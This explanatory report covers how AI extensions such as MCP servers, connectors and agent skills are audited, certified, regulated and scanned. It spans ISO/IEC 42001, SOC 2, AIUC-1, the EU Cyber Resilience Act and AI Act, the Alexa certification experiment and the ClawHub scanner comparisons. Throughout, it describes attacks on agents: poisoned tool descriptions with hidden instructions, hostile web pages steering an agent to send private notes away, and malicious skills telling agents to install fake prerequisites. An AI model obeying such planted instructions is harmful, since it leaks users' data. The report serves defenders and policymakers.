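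The scheme's main strength is that accreditation bodies check certifiers' competence and impartiality before accrediting them. Sensiba, an audit firm, dates the first US accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to September 2024. The certifier BSI holds accreditation from American, Dutch and British bodies. In India, NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) has assessors compare a certifier's procedures, clause by clause, with a general standard for certifiers of management systems and with ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements.

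Accreditation gives customers good reason to trust the auditor, but it doesn't mean the audit covered the connector. The connector may not contain any AI, since the language model that calls its tools belongs to another company. The notes company might have earned its certificate for a feature that summarises notes inside its own app. Customers would have to read the certificate's scope statement to find this out, because the logo doesn't show it.

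The standard is more useful for controlling extensions when the customer is certified. Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI systems, links the vetting of outside tools to the standard's controls on suppliers and tooling resources. If a bank holds the certificate, its auditor could reasonably ask how the bank decides which MCP servers its staff may connect. The auditor would check that the bank has a sensible process and follows it. But the bank could pass without its reviewers ever having faced a poisoned tool definition, so passing would not establish that they could spot one.

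### How the notes company's certificates bear on the five harms

A malicious publisher could obtain both documents, because auditors rely heavily on records that the company supplies, but the expense and months of work would deter most criminals. A customer can infer very little from a missing certificate, since State of AI found that most MCP server publishers had no certification or audit report. A customer who rejected every uncertified publisher would lose most of the ecosystem, including many hobbyists whose code is sound.

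The documents give some protection against an impostor if the customer uses them. They name a legal entity, so a fake notes company couldn't produce a report in the real one's name without forging it. But an MCP tool definition contains no link to an audit report, and an AI application that connects to the fake server can't detect that the report belongs to someone else. The customer has to ask the real notes company which address is its own.

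Both audits help most with honest mistakes, and SOC 2 helps more than ISO/IEC 42001. Controls on access, software changes and monitoring make it less likely that the notes company will leave its server open to anyone who finds the address, and more likely that someone will notice if it does. This benefit is indirect and depends on the audit covering the connector.

SOC 2 helps protect against unauthorised changes to a tool after it has been approved. A programmer who secretly redirected `search` to another company's computers would have to evade the notes company's approval process. But the company could still follow that process and rewrite its tool definitions or start keeping a copy of each query. A Type II report covers a period that has already ended, so even a customer who read it closely would learn of such a change late, if the auditor mentioned it at all.

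Neither document addresses harm from combining tools that are each sound on their own. The notes company's auditor doesn't know which email or browsing tools a customer's assistant also has, and the notes company doesn't control them. Only someone who examines the customer's own agent can test for such harm.

### AIUC-1 and the agent that uses the connector

AIUC-1 is the best-known attempt to audit AI agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Each certificate covers one or more named products. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* that Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, earned one for its Field Agents in May. According to State of AI, UiPath's March certificate covers three automation products.

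*What is AIUC-1* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved, describes a certification process that takes most applicants four to eight weeks. The applicant chooses which agents to submit. AIUC's staff compare the applicant's policies and safeguards with the standard and help fill the gaps. AIUC then attacks the agent, trying to extract data, trigger unsafe tool calls or plant instructions. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. If it does, AIUC issues the certificate.

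More auditors have joined since. Sensiba, which has provisional approval, names Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind alongside Schellman. BSI also audits the operational controls.

AIUC-1 is a poor fit for the notes connector because the connector isn't an agent, and there would be little to test for invented facts or harmful advice. The certificate matters for the connector when the customer's agent is certified. For example, a bank might give its certified customer-service agent access to the notes.

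Two requirements would then apply directly. In the January 2026 version, summarised in LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, D003 requires safeguards that stop an agent's tool calls from taking unauthorised actions or reaching restricted information, and D004 requires an outside party to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, describes the evidence behind these requirements. For the bank, this would include settings that specify which tools the agent may use, limits on the rate or value of its actions, and a log of its calls. The tester would then try to make the agent exceed those limits, perhaps by getting it to archive another customer's notes. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a bank could earn the certificate even if its agent archives notes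 without approval.

AIUC-1 can also catch some harmful combinations, because the tester attacks the agent together with its tools. For example, a tester could give the bank's agent a hostile web page and see whether the notes left the bank. It is less clear whether testers do this. Schellman's list of tests includes planted instructions and unsafe tool calls, but doesn't specify whether the attacks arrive through a user's messages or a third-party server's answers. The number of hostile scenarios doesn't settle the question either. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* puts it at over 5,000, and UiPath's three products went through more than 2,000.

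AIUC revises the standard every quarter, partly to keep up with new ways of building agents. The January version required vendor checks but mentioned only AI model suppliers, which would have left out the notes company. State of AI reports that AIUC's first-quarter revision added MCP security, third-party risk and agent identity. Pillar Security now considers the vendor rule (E006) and the rule limiting what an agent may access (B006) to be the ones that apply when a business vets outside tools. Because of these revisions, two agents with the same certificate may have met different requirements, so a customer needs to know which version the auditor used.

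Even then, the customer needs to know exactly what the auditor examined. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the applicant decides what counts as one and therefore which tools and data flows the audit covers. Zeltser, a security executive, advises customers to ask for a list of those tools and data flows. He also advises them to ask for the latest quarterly test result, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

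Later changes to the agent's tools are a harder problem. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that banks should reassess an agent after changes to its tools, connected systems or permissions. But a bank can only do this if it learns of the change, which the notes company may not announce. State of AI suggests that customers use contracts to require any vendor whose product relies on MCP servers to name those servers, give notice before their definitions change, log every tool call, and agree on who pays if a third-party server causes a breach.

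Many critics worry more about AIUC's multiple roles than about its criteria. AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that goes with them. It also approves the auditors, so no outside body oversees them as accreditation bodies do for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids them to consult on the systems they certify. The auditor Schellman says it doesn't advise applicants, but AIUC still does.

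Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears, because a company that pays claims itself has far more to lose from a lax certificate than one that earns a commission on another insurer's policies. Claims also tend to come well after the certificate has helped win the customer.

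AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few testers or methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". If every certified agent faces the same tests, an attack the tests miss could work against all those agents.

### Schemes that examine a single product

The most established check on individual apps comes from the App Defense Alliance, an industry group that Google founded in 2019 and that later moved to the Linux Foundation. Its Cloud Application Security Assessment draws on a published security standard for web applications. As of 2025, Google required apps to pass this assessment every year if they read Gmail or other restricted data and handled it on their own servers. If the notes company let customers save their Gmail messages as notes, it would need to pass before Google gave it general access to that data.

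This scheme has two advantages as a check on extensions. Access to sensitive data triggers it, so a little-used app that reads private email faces a check that Anthropic might reserve for a popular connector. Google also controls the data, so it can cut off an app that fails. But the scheme doesn't cover a connector that handles only its own company's notes. The scheme's criteria also deal with ordinary web security, so an app could pass even if its tool description contains hidden instructions to the model.

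The product-testing company UL offers a broader certificate, UL 3115, for products that contain AI. According to AI CERTs' *UL 3115*, UL issued UL 3115 in October 2025 and began certifying products within days. Certificates last three years, with annual follow-up checks. UL intends the certificate as a general supplement to existing standards for particular kinds of products, but MCP servers and skills have no such established standard.

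The MCP Server Security Standard (2026) could eventually become one. Daniel García and Alfonso Muñoz lead this community project, which released its first draft, version 0.1.0, in January. The draft advertises 24 controls, although its published catalogue lists 23. They cover matters such as which files a server can reach, how it checks logins and whether it keeps passwords out of its logs. Publishers choose among four levels according to the risk:

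| Level | Intended for | Controls | Who checks | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal and hobby projects | 6 | The publisher | 1–2 hours |
| 2 | Internal team tools | 12 | The publisher, with a scanner | 4–8 hours |
| 3 | Business and customer-facing services | 18 | The publisher's internal auditors | 1–2 weeks |
| 4 | Critical or regulated services | 24 | An outside security tester | 4–8 weeks |

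The notes connector would belong at level 3, where proper logins and a record of every tool call become mandatory. This would fix the missing logins that Kraishan's scan found. But outside testing starts only at level 4, so customers would have to rely on the notes company's own claim that it meets the standard.

The controls do much less about tool poisoning. The MCP Server Security Standard's *MCP-INPUT-01 — JSON Schema Validation* requires a server to reject any input that doesn't fit the format in its tool definition, and presents this partly as a defence against poisoning. But it checks what the model sends to the tool, while poisoned text goes from the tool to the model. A dishonest publisher also writes both the definition and the code that enforces it. None of the catalogue's controls requires anyone to confirm that a description or behaviour label is true.

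Few people seem to have adopted the draft. In March 2026 an index of open-source software recorded 68 GitHub stars, a rough measure of interest, for the project. The project lists one compliant platform, a directory of MCP servers called MCP-Hub, and is still looking for more maintainers. It plans to include a framework for a certification programme in version 1.0, due in the last quarter of 2026. The project also proposed its own table of equivalents, which for example matches level 3 to SOC 2, but an accountant preparing a SOC 2 report has no obligation to accept it.

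An accredited certificate for MCP servers or skills is therefore still a plan at best. State of AI compared the main schemes in April and concluded that none gave business customers an auditable way to govern MCP servers. Microsoft calls its review of servers certification, but the review is for its own product. Legal conformity assessment raises separate questions because it starts from the duties that a law imposes.

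### Guidance that certifies nothing

Publishers can also cite a growing number of security guides. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of the main risks of MCP and of agent skills. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, publishes papers on securing MCP. The US standards agency NIST offers a general framework for managing AI risk and has drafted a cybersecurity profile for AI. Zeltser notes that neither leads directly to a certificate. An engineer at the notes company could learn a lot from these documents, but a claim to be "OWASP compliant" would mean little, because a list of risks has no pass mark and OWASP doesn't examine the server.

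The Cloud Security Alliance's work on MCP is closer to an audit but is not one. State of AI reports that by April 2026 the Alliance had published lists of the ten main risks for MCP servers and for the applications that connect to them. It had also built a scanner that scores a server's weaknesses, set up a public database of the results, and begun preparing baseline controls. Volunteers maintain the database, and no independent auditor vouches for its entries. The notes company could appear there with a good score from a scan of code it has since replaced.

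Some guidance deals with harms that the certificates miss. *Securing the Integration Protocol*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes widely used security advice, says that a request from the model should never count as permission, and that the server or a gateway must decide separately whether this user may call this tool on this data. If the bank followed that advice and its gateway denied email to any agent working on customers' notes, a hostile web page could still cause the model to try to send the notes to a stranger, but the gateway would refuse the call.

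## What the law requires of extension makers and AI providers

The notes company can decline every review and audit described so far if it is willing to lose some listings and customers, but it has to obey the law. In Europe, the most important law for extensions is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). It sets security rules for software and connected hardware, which makers must show they meet before they sell. According to the law firm Steptoe, the CRA applies to any company that supplies the EU market, wherever it is based. An American notes company with European customers therefore has to work out whether its connector is covered.

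Lawmakers wrote the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) with products like phone apps, routers and baby monitors in mind, and it fits AI extensions unevenly. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

### Which extensions count as products

The CRA covers "products with digital elements", which are software or hardware products that connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. The European Commission published guidance on its reading of this definition in July 2026, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the main question is where the software runs. Apps that users download and install are products, as are browser extensions, but web applications that people only reach through a browser usually aren't. A local MCP server should be covered because, much like a browser extension, the user obtains it and runs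 it on their own machine.

The guidance isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the CRA means. It's also slightly unclear whether the guidance has been formally adopted. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes it as adopted, but *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, a page on the independent site cyberresilienceact.eu, describes it as approved and awaiting formal adoption once all the translations are ready.

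Remote servers are harder to classify. If the notes company runs its MCP server on its own machines, customers only enter an address and install nothing. The server is then a service, which the CRA doesn't cover by itself. But the CRA does cover "remote data processing" that belongs to a product. Remote processing belongs to a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's maker developed the software or took responsibility for it.

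Suppose that the company also offers a small local program that forwards requests to the same server. The program is a product, and the server passes all three tests because the program can't search any notes without it. Whether the CRA covers the server code could therefore depend on whether customers download a forwarding program. A company that wanted to avoid the CRA would have a reason to offer only a remote address, as about half the entries in the official MCP registry already do.

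The notes company's phone app is a product, and it can't work without the database that holds the notes, so the CRA covers the database. It probably doesn't cover the MCP server in front of the database, because the app works without it. That argument would be weaker if the company advertised working with AI assistants as one of the app's functions.

Cloud services outside the CRA may still fall under Directive 2022/2555, an older EU law on the security of networks and information systems that applies to medium-sized and larger providers of online software. It covers how an organisation manages its security, so, like a SOC 2 audit, it could leave `archive_note` untested.

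Skills raise a different problem because the CRA defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code. A script inside a skill is clearly code, but a page of instructions in ordinary English probably isn't, even though an agent may follow both. A skill that told an agent to upload a user's files could therefore fall outside the definition if its author wrote the instruction in English rather than as a script.

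### Free and open-source extensions

The CRA applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Charging a price is the obvious sign of one, but a free product can also be commercial. The European Union gives the examples of a maker that uses free software to earn money from other services, and one that requires users to hand over personal data for reasons other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

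The CRA is more lenient towards open-source software, which it defines as software whose code is open to everyone and whose licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A plugin whose code is public, as Anthropic's directory requires, would not count as open source if its licence forbade copying.

For software that does qualify, the publisher's duties depend on money and on who the publisher is. Orrick summarises the Commission's reading:

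| Publisher | What they offer | Duties under the CRA |
|---|---|---|
| A company or an individual | An open-source extension for a price | All the duties of a manufacturer |
| A company | A free version beside a paid one | The lighter duties of a "steward" for the free version |
| An individual | A free version | None |

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that supports the development of open-source software over the long term. It must write a security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with the authorities and report certain attacks. It may not put the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, on the software, and the authorities can't fine it for breaking the CRA.

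Small developers worried about donations because the CRA lists donations that exceed a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. According to the Commission, a donation link doesn't make a project commercial, even if donations exceed costs, unless users in effect have to donate to get the software or some of its functions. Optional paid support doesn't make free software commercial either.

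### What makers have to do

A manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. It has to consider how people are likely to use the product as well as how it intends them to, and then decide how each of the CRA's security requirements applies. Among other requirements, an extension must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, block unauthorised access, and process only the data it needs. A server that let anyone call its tools without a login would clearly fail the second of these, and a `search` tool that asked for the user's whole conversation would probably fail the third.

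After the sale, the manufacturer must also keep a list of the main software components in the product, test the product regularly, and provide security fixes without delay and normally free of charge. These duties last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The manufacturer's name and contact details must accompany the product, which gives customers another way to spot an impostor.

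None of the CRA's security requirements mentions tool definitions, behaviour labels or instructions hidden in text, but the general duty to assess risks may still cover them. A company that builds an MCP server knows that a language model will read everything the server returns, so the company would struggle to justify a risk assessment that ignored planted instructions. The manufacturer must also warn users of foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks. For the notes connector, one such circumstance might be its use alongside a tool that sends email. These duties don't yet apply, so it is unknown how strictly the authorities will interpret them.

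### Who does the assessing

Under the CRA, most manufacturers assess their own products. The manufacturer writes the technical documentation, tests the product, and signs a declaration that it meets the requirements. The manufacturer then adds the CE mark, which for software can go on a website. A CE mark on an extension would usually mean that its maker had checked it, but a customer could easily mistake it for an outside body's approval.

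Stricter rules apply to products on two lists:

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most software | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Password managers, browsers, operating systems, virtual assistants for smart homes | The manufacturer if it fully applies recognised standards, and otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | An outside body, or a European certification scheme if a suitable one exists |
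| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A European certification scheme if the Commission requires one, and otherwise as for class II |

AI extensions aren't on either list, so an extension's class depends on its core function. An MCP server that stores a user's passwords would be a password manager and belong in class I, but a notes server that included a password field would not. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation 2025/2392* (2025) gives the similar example of a news app, which does not face the stricter procedure just because it contains a browser. Makers of open-source products on the important list can still assess themselves if they publish their technical documentation.

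The class I rule depends on standards that may not be ready in time. Manufacturers can assess a class I product themselves only if they follow standards that the EU has formally recognised, or use an equivalent specification or certificate. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had recognised no standards for the CRA, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The standards bodies are due to deliver the product-specific standards by the end of 2026. If the EU hasn't recognised one for password managers by December 2027, the maker of the password server will probably need an outside body to assess it. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to book early because these bodies have limited capacity.

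An outside assessment under the CRA examines the product more directly than a SOC 2 audit does. In the most relevant procedure, the assessor studies the design documents, tests critical parts of the product, and issues a certificate for that design. The manufacturer must then tell the assessor about any change that might affect the result. To be independent, the assessor can't advise on the design of the products it assesses, and the pay of its managers and assessors can't depend on the results. AIUC would not qualify under these rules because it advises the applicants it certifies.

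### Reporting attacks, and the duties that start in 2027

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. If an attacker used a flaw in the notes company's local program to read customers' files, the company would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform.

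The company must also tell affected users. This matters more for extensions than for most software, because MCP doesn't warn them when something goes wrong with an installed server. The reporting duty covers products that were already on sale, and it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. It doesn't cover attacks the manufacturer knew about before 11 September.

The CRA otherwise doesn't apply to products that went on sale before 11 December 2027 until someone substantially modifies them. Even then, Orrick notes, the manufacturer doesn't have to bring the entire product into compliance. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's intended purpose or creates security risks that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment. After a substantial modification, the manufacturer has to assess the product again, but it needn't repeat tests on unchanged parts.

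If the notes company added a tool called `delete_all_notes`, that would probably count as a substantial change, while correcting a spelling mistake in a tool description would not. But the company makes this judgement itself, and fewer changes would count as substantial if its risk assessment had foreseen many features. When a maker assesses its own software, an outsider would have little chance to object unless the authorities asked to see the documents.

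National authorities enforce the CRA. They can fine a manufacturer that breaches the main duties up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can't fine micro and small businesses for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### What AI companies have to do about other people's extensions

An AI company that offers a desktop or phone app is the manufacturer of that app. If it builds someone else's extension into the app, it must take care that the extension doesn't weaken the app's security. It might check the extension for a CE mark, look at its history of security updates, search public vulnerability databases or run its own tests. The European Union describes this duty as applying during the product's design and development. The duty therefore doesn't seem to cover extensions that users add later, which is how most connectors are added.

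The AI company might also be a distributor, a business that supplies someone else's product without altering it. Before supplying a product, a distributor must check that it has a CE mark and comes with the required information and documents. A distributor must stop supplying a product if it has reason to believe the product breaks the rules. Distributors don't have to test products themselves, so this duty would add a paperwork check to the reviews that the platforms already do.

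It is unclear whether running a directory makes an AI company a distributor. Merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't, and a directory that lists the addresses of remote servers supplies no software. OpenAI's directory comes closer to distribution because OpenAI delivers uploaded skills, which can include scripts, to users of a commercial product. A court might treat that as distribution or as hosting on a repository.

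### The AI Act and written agreements with suppliers

The EU's AI Act, a separate 2024 law, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. If a high-risk system is also a product under the CRA and meets the CRA's security requirements, the CRA treats it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act covers suppliers. Suppose a software firm sells a system that ranks job applicants and reads interview notes through the notes connector. The firm and the notes company must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the firm needs from the notes company to comply with the Act. For example, the notes company might explain exactly what `search` returns and provide a test account.

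The agreement gives the firm a way to get answers, but it isn't an assessment of the connector. Nobody outside the two companies has to test `search`, and the AI Act lets the makers of many high-risk systems do their own assessments. Most uses of AI assistants aren't high-risk, so Article 25(4) doesn't apply when an office manager connects an ordinary assistant to the notes service to prepare an agenda.

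The article also exempts suppliers that offer a tool to the public under a free and open-source licence. This spares volunteers from negotiating contracts with every company that uses their code. The firm selling the ranking system still has to comply, so if it chose a free notes server, it would have to find out for itself how the server worked.

These duties are not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

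### The United States

The United States has no federal law like the CRA that requires publishers to assess AI extensions before offering them. The Federal Trade Commission doesn't approve extensions in advance, but it can act against a company that deceives its customers, such as a notes company that lied about what it did with people's searches.

California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, sets up a registry of AI auditors. The registry could help a customer find out who an auditor is, but it doesn't by itself oblige the notes company to hire one. SB 813, also from California, concerns independent organisations that assess AI models and systems rather than the ordinary software those systems call, so it probably doesn't cover a connector that contains no AI.

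### The notes connector and a free skill

If the notes company offers its connector only as a remote server, the CRA does not require anyone to assess the connector. The law covers the database behind it because the phone app needs that database, and it may regulate the company's general security if the company is large enough, but neither rule covers the three tools themselves.

If the company also offers a local program, it must assess that program together with the server the program depends on. This applies even if the program is free, because the company earns money from subscriptions to the notes service. Notes software isn't on either of the stricter lists, so the company can do the assessment itself. From December 2027, it will need a risk assessment, technical documentation, test reports, a signed declaration and a CE mark before it puts a new program on the market. It already has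 to report attacks. No outsider has to check whether the label on `archive_note` is accurate. The company also has no control over which other tools a customer connects.

Suppose a retired bookkeeper writes a skill that turns meeting notes into minutes, adds a short script to format the result, and posts it online for free. The CRA doesn't require anyone to assess it, because she isn't engaged in a commercial activity. A donation link on her page wouldn't change that, and neither would popularity, since the exemption has no limit on the number of users. A platform might scan the skill before listing it, but only under its own policy. A company that built the skill into a product it sold in the EU would have to take care that the skill didn't make the product less secure.

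If she began to charge €2 for it, she would become a manufacturer and would have to write a risk assessment, sign a declaration and, in most cases, provide security fixes for five years. The CRA lets very small businesses use a simpler form for the documentation, but many hobbyists in her position would probably still keep their skills free.

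## How well reviews and scanners find bad extensions

The law leaves most extension makers to assess themselves, so users depend mainly on the platforms' reviewers and scanning software to catch bad extensions. Either can pass a harmful extension or flag a harmless one. Researchers measure the first kind of error by submitting extensions they know to be bad and counting how many get through, and the second by checking a sample of flagged extensions by hand. Nobody seems to have published either figure for the Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic directories, so the evidence comes from older voice assistants and open registries.

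### Alexa skills that broke the rules on purpose

The most thorough test of a review process, *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020), predates today's AI agents. It examined how Amazon and Google certified the small apps (Amazon's "skills" and Google's "actions") that outside developers wrote for their voice assistants. The apps' code ran on the developer's own server, as a remote MCP server's does, so reviewers couldn't read it. The skills that agents load today are instead folders of instructions.

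Between April 2019 and July 2020, a team at Clemson University submitted 234 Alexa skills and 381 Google actions, each of which deliberately broke one of 55 rules on content and privacy. Some carried advertisements or false medical claims, and others asked children for their names. The team made the violations easy to find. Many skills gave a single response and then closed, and the children's story skills asked for personal information in their opening words. To protect real users, the team added spoken warnings to the most harmful content, removed each violation soon after certification, and deleted any data it collected.

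| Submissions | Number | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

The 100% for Alexa includes second and third attempts. Amazon certified 193 of the 234 skills (82%) the first time and rejected 41. Nine of those rejections were about the user interface, so Amazon turned down at most 32 skills, about one in seven, for breaking a policy. The team then changed the rejected skills so that a short test was unlikely to reach the violation, and resubmitted them until they passed. The same method did not get the remaining 233 actions past Google.

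Cheng and colleagues couldn't see how either company worked, so they inferred the causes from the feedback they received and the data their skills recorded. Testers usually tried fewer than three responses. Amazon also relied heavily on a form in which developers declared what their skills did. The team declared on the form that one children's skill did not collect personal information. Amazon certified the skill even though its database contained full names that Amazon's testers had typed in. Results also varied between attempts. Amazon twice rejected a skill containing hate speech, for a different reason each time, and then certified it with the same content.

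The researchers also suspected a commercial motive. Both companies rewarded developers for producing more skills, and Amazon set no limit on how many each developer could publish, while Google normally allowed 12. A single account once submitted 20 skills to Amazon within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved them all the same day. Cheng and colleagues had no evidence that Amazon let bad skills in deliberately, but a company that wants a large catalogue has a reason not to slow submissions down.

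Google's reviewers couldn't read the developers' code either, but they rejected all 24 children's actions with content unsuitable for some ages, which shows that strictness was partly a choice. However, they certified 10 of 11 general actions that made false or misleading medical claims. A false claim about a medicine is harder to spot than an unsuitable joke because recognising it takes knowledge or research.

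After the team reported its findings, Amazon said it had added certification checks, and Google said it would keep improving its processes. Neither reply included an estimate of how many bad skills would now get through. A later analysis of 90,194 Alexa skills, summarised in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), also found that vetting was weak and that developers could change their code after approval.

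Users expected much more of certification. In a survey of 203 users that accompanied the Clemson experiment, 71% of Alexa users and 90% of Google users said they would definitely or probably trust the company to detect inappropriate content.

The 2020 numbers can't be used as estimates for today's AI directories, because the companies, rules and tests are different and the planted violations mostly concerned content, not password theft. But the weaknesses the team described could easily recur. OpenAI's reviewers start from test cases the publisher wrote, and Anthropic often lists a connector after an automated scan and a set of declarations by its developer. Someone could repeat the experiment on these directories, with the companies' permission, and the results would be better evidence about their reviews than any published policy.

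### Three scanners on one registry

The security firm Koi Research found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%, in an early audit of ClawHub, the skill registry that the ClawHavoc attackers targeted. The firm later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew.

By the end of May, ClawHub held 67,453 skills and ran three kinds of scanner on them. Koc and colleagues compared the results. All six authors work for either the OpenClaw Foundation, whose project includes ClawHub, or the chip company NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

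| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 that ClawHub called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files in the skill, checked by about 70 antivirus engines and against lists of suspicious addresses | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 (72.8%) |
| Static analysis | Warning patterns in code and text, such as a password written into a script | 4,434 (6.6%) | 26 (12.6%) |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | What the instructions tell an agent to do, and how much access they need | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 (6.8%) |
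| None of the three | | 31,853 skills had no flag (47.2%) | 50 had no flag (24.3%) |

The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Static analysis and SkillSpector agreed most often, but of the skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10.4%. All three scanners flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. Of the skills that any scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one.

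The 10.4% overlap between SkillSpector and static analysis understates how much they agree. SkillSpector flagged almost half the registry, so the overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis did, and it flagged 79% of them. VirusTotal and static analysis make a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Both flagged the same 586 skills, an overlap of 6.5%. Two scanners flagging the same numbers of skills at random would have shared about 343, so these two agreed only somewhat more than chance would predict.

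The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. One skill on ClawHub copies a user's meeting notes into local files, using the login the user already has. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, which was a fair warning that it handles private notes. The registry judged it clean because it did what it openly said it would do. An antivirus engine looks for known malicious software, so it would not flag this skill. It would flag a password-stealing program with innocent instructions, which SkillSpector would miss.

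The table's final column needs more caution. Its "malicious" verdicts came from ClawScan, ClawHub's automated review, in which an AI model (nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5) weighs the scanners' findings together with information about each skill's origin. ClawScan labeled 206 skills malicious, 25,504 suspicious and the rest clean. Of the 206, 50 had not been flagged by any scanner.

These figures don't establish that the scanners miss a quarter of malicious skills. ClawHub has not published human checks of the verdicts, so some could be wrong. The registry also uses "malicious" for more than malware. It applied the word to a browser-automation skill that openly promoted ways around websites' defences against bots. That skill might not harm the person who installed it, and an antivirus engine shouldn't be expected to flag it. On the other hand, VirusTotal's 72.8% could be too high, because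 the model saw VirusTotal's result before it decided and a flag could have influenced its verdict.

Koc and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the verdicts a "silver standard", meaning useful labels but not established facts. They conclude that a registry needs several layers of checks and should not let one scanner decide what to block. That conclusion also suits two organisations that run such a system and supply part of it. Still, the main finding, that the scanners disagree, doesn't depend on whether any verdict is right, so it is more reliable than the share of malicious skills caught.

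The known attacks on ClawHub are also an unusually easy test for scanners, because many of them are so similar. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of test cases for scanners, includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Of these, 607 (86.3%) told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting an ordinary-looking task. A scanner that recognised this trick would score well on these skills but might miss other kinds of attack. The researchers therefore added malicious skills they had generated themselves.

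Scanners have done much worse when researchers tested them on a wider range of attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested existing scanners on 120 malicious servers generated for the study, ten for each of 12 types of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, detected only four, all with hidden instructions in their tool descriptions. Developers may have improved it since, and it was not designed to catch every type of attack in the set. But a clean result from mcp-scan was weak evidence that a server was safe.

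### What people find when they check the alarms

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, studied scanners on a much larger collection of MCP servers. Published server code often won't start without repairs, so the team used AI agents to set up and fix the servers. They collected 64,611 distinct servers and got more than 37,000 running so that researchers could observe them. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky.

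The team had two reasons to distrust that figure. When people checked a sample of the alerts, fewer than half were right. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results. Even if every alert had been right, a warning on 97 of every 100 servers would hardly help anyone choose between them.

Chen and colleagues' check of a sample measures the share of alerts that are correct, not the share of servers that are dangerous, so it doesn't show that half of the servers are safe. If a server has four alerts, and each has an even chance of being right regardless of the others, the chance that at least one is right is about 94%. But a correct alert may point to a trivial fault.

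Other scanners produce very different totals. Tim Schipper, a software developer, reports in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026) that his scanner, MCP Observatory, puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Much of the gap probably comes from what each scanner counts. More than half of the 45,525 safety findings in his database are instances of a single code pattern that he rates at the lowest severity. A scanner that counted every server with that pattern as risky would report a high total.

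Schipper also points out that dashboards tend to use the same green mark for servers where the scanner found nothing and servers whose code it never read. His own site labels the unread ones "insufficient evidence". In September, that label applied to 1,944 servers that would otherwise have had a reassuring grade. The distinction matters most for remote servers such as the notes connector, because their code stays with the publisher. Schipper has an interest in promoting his approach, but anyone can check whether a dashboard makes the distinction.

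A stricter test of an alert is whether an attacker could exploit the flaw it describes. Alfredo Oliveira and David Fiser, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, used AI to look for vulnerabilities in more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code. They report in *Hunt Them All* that 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. This is consistent with Kraishan's finding that 56% of the alerts in his own scan were correct, because an alert can describe the code correctly even if an attacker has no way to reach the flaw.

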